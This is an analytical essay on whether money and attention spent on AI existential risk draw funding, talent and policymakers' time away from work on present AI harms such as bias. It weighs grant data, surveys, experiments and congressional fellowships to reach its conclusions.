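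**Policies.** President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference, though introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. Officials had clearly not dropped present harms, but nobody can know whether they would have done more if extinction had not been discussed. Britain's AI Safety Summit that November is evidence for a trade-off, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The author discounts this evidence because international meetings have a reason to concentrate on global dangers.

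The study used Google data to estimate how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 topics, people and organizations, after allowing for general interest in AI. The effect was indistinguishable from zero for ten of them. A rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk was associated with increases of 0.3 in searches for AJL and 0.4 for the linguist Emily Bender, a critic of large language models, and with decreases of 0.3 for copyright and 0.1 for "AI ethics". The study treats copyright as the only possible exception to its conclusion, but the range for "AI ethics" is also entirely below zero. These estimates assume that no outside event affected both kinds of search, which the study acknowledges is unrealistic. Searches also measure public curiosity, which may have little to do with grants.

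Critics such as Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023, so they had not become less visible. Part of the increase may have come from the debate over existential risk, since journalists covering predictions of extinction often want a skeptic to quote. However, the growth in followers doesn't show that funding for the critics' work also grew.

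**Funding.** The author listed 11 grants from Ford and MacArthur to AJL, DAIR and another nonprofit, AI for the People:

| Recipient | 2019–2020 | 2021 | 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AJL | $0.41 million | $0.57 million | $1.83 million | $2.81 million |
| AI for the People | – | $0.50 million | $0.35 million | $0.85 million |
| DAIR | – | $2.00 million | $1.10 million | $3.10 million |
| **Total** | **$0.41 million** | **$3.07 million** | **$3.28 million** | **$6.76 million** |

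The study's 2023 column lists $500,000 from MacArthur for AJL, but MacArthur's records show $250,000. The column also omits MacArthur's $450,000 for DAIR. Correcting both errors raises the 2023 total to $3.48 million, which slightly strengthens the study's argument.

Ford made its two 2023 awards in August, months after existential risk became news, so funding did not collapse immediately. But foundations plan grants far ahead, so a slower effect could have appeared later. Ford and MacArthur awarded DAIR and AJL a combined $2.57 million in 2021, $3.13 million in 2023 and $3.01 million in 2025. The total fell by 4% between the last two rounds, while Coefficient's AI safety spending more than doubled between 2024 and 2025 alone. The total would probably have fallen further if existential-risk money were drawing funds away from these two groups, though their grants might have grown faster without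 that money.

The study also counts the $200 million pledge of November 2023 as a sign of healthy funding. Much of that money had probably already been granted, so the pledge is weaker evidence than it seemed at the time.

Defenders of AI safety often note that few people accuse climate campaigners of distracting from habitat loss or overfishing. The author doubts this comparison because hardly any environmentalists care only about immediate damage, so few have reason to complain, whereas many AI critics reject existential risk altogether. Concern about the climate may even have drawn attention away from air pollution, which contributes to about 10% of deaths worldwide. The comparison is evidence that two concerns can coexist, but not that they do in AI.

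Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, also judge the diversion claim largely unsupported. They note that in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias might prioritize cleaning a model's training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider ineffective. The paper relies partly on the Forum study, so it is not independent confirmation, and one of its authors works at the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit.

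### Experiments on public concern

Experiments can test more directly whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter, and in the third they gave all three ratings.

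The existential-risk headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they had read.

One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was not quite statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no such effect, so the earlier result may have been due to chance.

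These experiments measured people's opinions just after they had read a few headlines. Years of news coverage could have a different effect, and foundation program officers and Senate aides face choices that survey participants don't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar view, that the findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle whether it affects institutions and funding.

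### Shared donors

Ford's endowment came from cars and Coefficient's money from Facebook, so a grant from one doesn't reduce the other's budget. Existential-risk funding could still take resources from work on present harms in other ways, such as by competing for donors who support both, for students and staff, or for policymakers' time.

A few funders support both kinds of work. The Packard Foundation's grant for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and the McGovern Foundation's grant for work on language models total $850,000. Even if it had all come from money meant for present harms, it would be only about 2% of the lower estimate of a year's funding for that work.

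The National Science Foundation has also supported both sides, with one program on fairness and one on safety. Open Philanthropy paid a quarter of the safety program's cost, which reduced the pressure on the agency's own budget. Without outside money, a public agency with a fixed budget might have to choose between the two.

Some existential-risk money pays for work on other subjects. Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine told Politico that the organization funded many AI policy groups "who don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". CSET, which depends mainly on Open Philanthropy, said some of its researchers emphasized AI's present harms. Neither statement includes a dollar figure, so it is unclear how much of this money goes to work on present harms.

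The most useful evidence on foundations' own choices comes from the European AI & Society Fund, which funds AI harms organizations. Its 2023 review, *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?*, draws on interviews with 11 European foundations and a program manager at MacArthur. The review attributes tight budgets to the war in Ukraine, the climate emergency and inflation, and doesn't mention competition from existential risk. It also found that the "media frenzy" after ChatGPT's release helped persuade foundations to fund work on AI and society. This is evidence that attention to AI can help both sides, although the frenzy was about AI in general.

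The MacArthur manager said US funding for work on AI bias was already falling. It had risen in 2020 during the protests over police killings of Black Americans, so the decline may have followed fading interest in racial justice. The European AI & Society Fund has grown since the review, from 14 partner foundations to the 18 behind its later €10 million pledge.

### Students and staff

Open Philanthropy has paid for student groups at many universities. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in a year and a half, many led by students on Open Philanthropy's fellowship. Open Philanthropy also gave more than $1.5 million to start a program on existential risk at Stanford.

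A Washington Post article said Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to fight rogue AI. An Open Philanthropy staff member replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, that the figure was the organization's total spending on AI over eight years, counting work on effective altruism and other existential risks as partly about AI. Less than 5% went to student activities. That is up to $25 million, about four times DAIR's documented funding since its launch. The article's figure of $80,000 a year for student leaders was the top rate for full-time work in an expensive city, and most grants were much smaller. One group's typical budget was about $7,500, including $2,800 for food at events and $1,500 for books.

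This money probably persuaded some students to work on AI safety, but its effect on other causes depends on what they would have done otherwise. Gabriel Mukobi, who helped organize Stanford's group, had previously worried most about animal welfare. His case suggests a loss to farm animals, though one student is weak evidence about the others. The founder of a policy group at George Washington University estimates in *Reflections on building an AI policy student group* that several members became substantially more likely to choose careers in AI policy, where they could work on either existential risks or present harms.

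There is even less evidence on whether existential-risk funding draws staff away from AI harms organizations. Some European groups told their funder that a lack of core support forced them to offer short, "borderline precarious" contracts. A safety nonprofit with a large multi-year grant can offer more job security, so AI harms organizations could lose researchers who would suit either employer. Nobody appears to have counted how often this happens.

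### Policymakers' time

The case that existential-risk funding diverts attention from present harms is strongest in Congress, where members have little time for AI and few technical advisers. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Three senators leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow. Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to get a license to build advanced AI, also had one.

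Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress might consider AI only once before losing interest: "And if you only have one shot, what do you do?" If he is right, time that Congress spends on extinction risk leaves it less time to address discrimination, even though different donors fund the two sides. Deborah Raji, who worked on AJL's bounty project, added that licensing would entrench the companies that could afford to comply.

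Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program had no policy goals, didn't select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk and didn't assign them to particular offices. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document was more equivocal, saying that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity. Not every fellow worked on existential risk. Young's fellow worked on biosecurity, and one at the Senate Commerce Committee worked mostly on a law about computer chips.

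In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp describe the fellow in Heinrich's office as a direct channel of influence, because Heinrich later became one of the senators leading AI policy. The placement shows that a fairly small grant can put someone close to an important decision, though not that the fellow had anything to do with Heinrich's later role or changed the senator's views. By comparison, five technology companies spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022 (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*), which is 23 times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first fellows.

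The evidence of influence is better for RAND, a large think tank that received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff that spring and testified to a Senate panel in September. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". RAND says its funders can't influence its conclusions. Even if that is true, the money can affect which experts have time to brief Congress.

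Critics of existential-risk funding also had some access to policymakers. Raji attended a Senate forum on AI in September 2023, and AJL and the American Civil Liberties Union helped organize a briefing on civil rights that Senator Cory Booker attended. Campos and Schiff conclude that AI ethics has been unusually successful at attracting policy attention for such a new field, with sections on ethics in most government AI strategies. However, mentioning ethics in a strategy is easy for a government and may not lead to a rule.

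Some critics also argue that talk of extinction suits technology companies because it draws attention from the harms they cause now. That argument has become harder to maintain because parts of the industry now regard the existential-risk movement as an opponent. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who started a political fund for the industry's cause, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane has blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" for a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home. Companies may still benefit from particular safety rules, as Raji argues about licensing.

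### Research agendas and separate fields

Funders can also influence research through the words they use. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that people often define AI safety as work on catastrophic harms, which leaves out research that questions that focus. A funder with an "AI safety" program can then reject a study of biased hiring software as off-topic, however good it is. This can happen without any hostility to the study, and its author may stop applying.

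*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found that over 80% of collaborations in AI safety and ethics stayed within one field. It classified papers by searching for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, with a language model as a second filter, and then examined the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Only 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field were linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when the field labels in the same network were shuffled at random.

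That difference is real but modest. By the study's classification, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so more people may engage with both than the headline figure suggests.

The study doesn't show that funding caused the divide, because it contains no data on grants. It mentions separate "funding streams" only in its recommendations, along with conferences and academic departments. Computer scientists who test models and sociologists who study welfare offices might seldom write together even if one foundation paid them all. Funders may also have chosen sides in a divide that already existed. A better test would match grants to authors and check whether people who worked across both fields stopped after receiving money from one side.

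### The neglectedness argument

Open Philanthropy defended its priorities by arguing that existential risk was neglected. Levine told The Washington Post that algorithmic racism deserved a robust response, but that theoretical risks "were not garnering sufficient attention from others", partly because people considered them speculative. He compared them to pandemics before the coronavirus. The argument was reasonable in 2016, when Open Philanthropy began to prioritize these risks and few other donors were interested.

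The neglectedness argument for funding existential risk is weaker now that existential risk receives an estimated five to 13 times as much money as present harms. But neglectedness is only one of Coefficient's three criteria, and a large enough problem can deserve more money even when it already has more. If each doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to the problem's importance divided by the money it already receives. After adjusting for how much progress money can make on each problem, existential risk would have to be more than five times as important as present harms for an extra dollar to do more good there, or more than 13 times as important at the high estimate.

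Many people who take extinction risk seriously would accept either ratio. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, before counting future generations. If the $566 million spent on AI safety in 2025 reduced that chance by 0.01 percentage points, it would save 800,000 lives on average, at about $700 each. If the reduction were a thousand times smaller, the cost would be about $700,000 per life. The case for the present split depends on which figure is closer to the truth, and nobody can measure that.

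Müller and Spielkamp object to this kind of calculation. They argue that surveys of experts about unprecedented events produce personal judgments, which deserve less confidence than observed frequencies. Once a calculation includes a vast number of future people, even a tiny probability outweighs every present concern. They also hold that rights should not be traded against expected benefits to others. If an algorithm wrongly denies someone welfare, that person's claim on the government is no weaker because another problem is larger.

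The probability is uncertain, so it could also be higher than the experts think. The objection about rights is harder to answer with numbers, but it applies more clearly to what governments owe people than to where a private donor should give. A foundation that pays for malaria nets, for example, also leaves many people's rights undefended.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, asks why society shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. Society can care about both, but a program officer with $10 million still has to divide the money between them.

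The two goals may also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present AI harms can make other catastrophes more likely. Müller and Spielkamp give an example in which human rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate against a global threat. If that chain is plausible, a grantmaker concerned only with extinction would have a reason to fund some AI harms organizations. The size of the effect is as uncertain as the benefit of technical safety research, so the grantmaker would have reason to compare the two kinds of grants rather than rule out AI harms organizations in advance.
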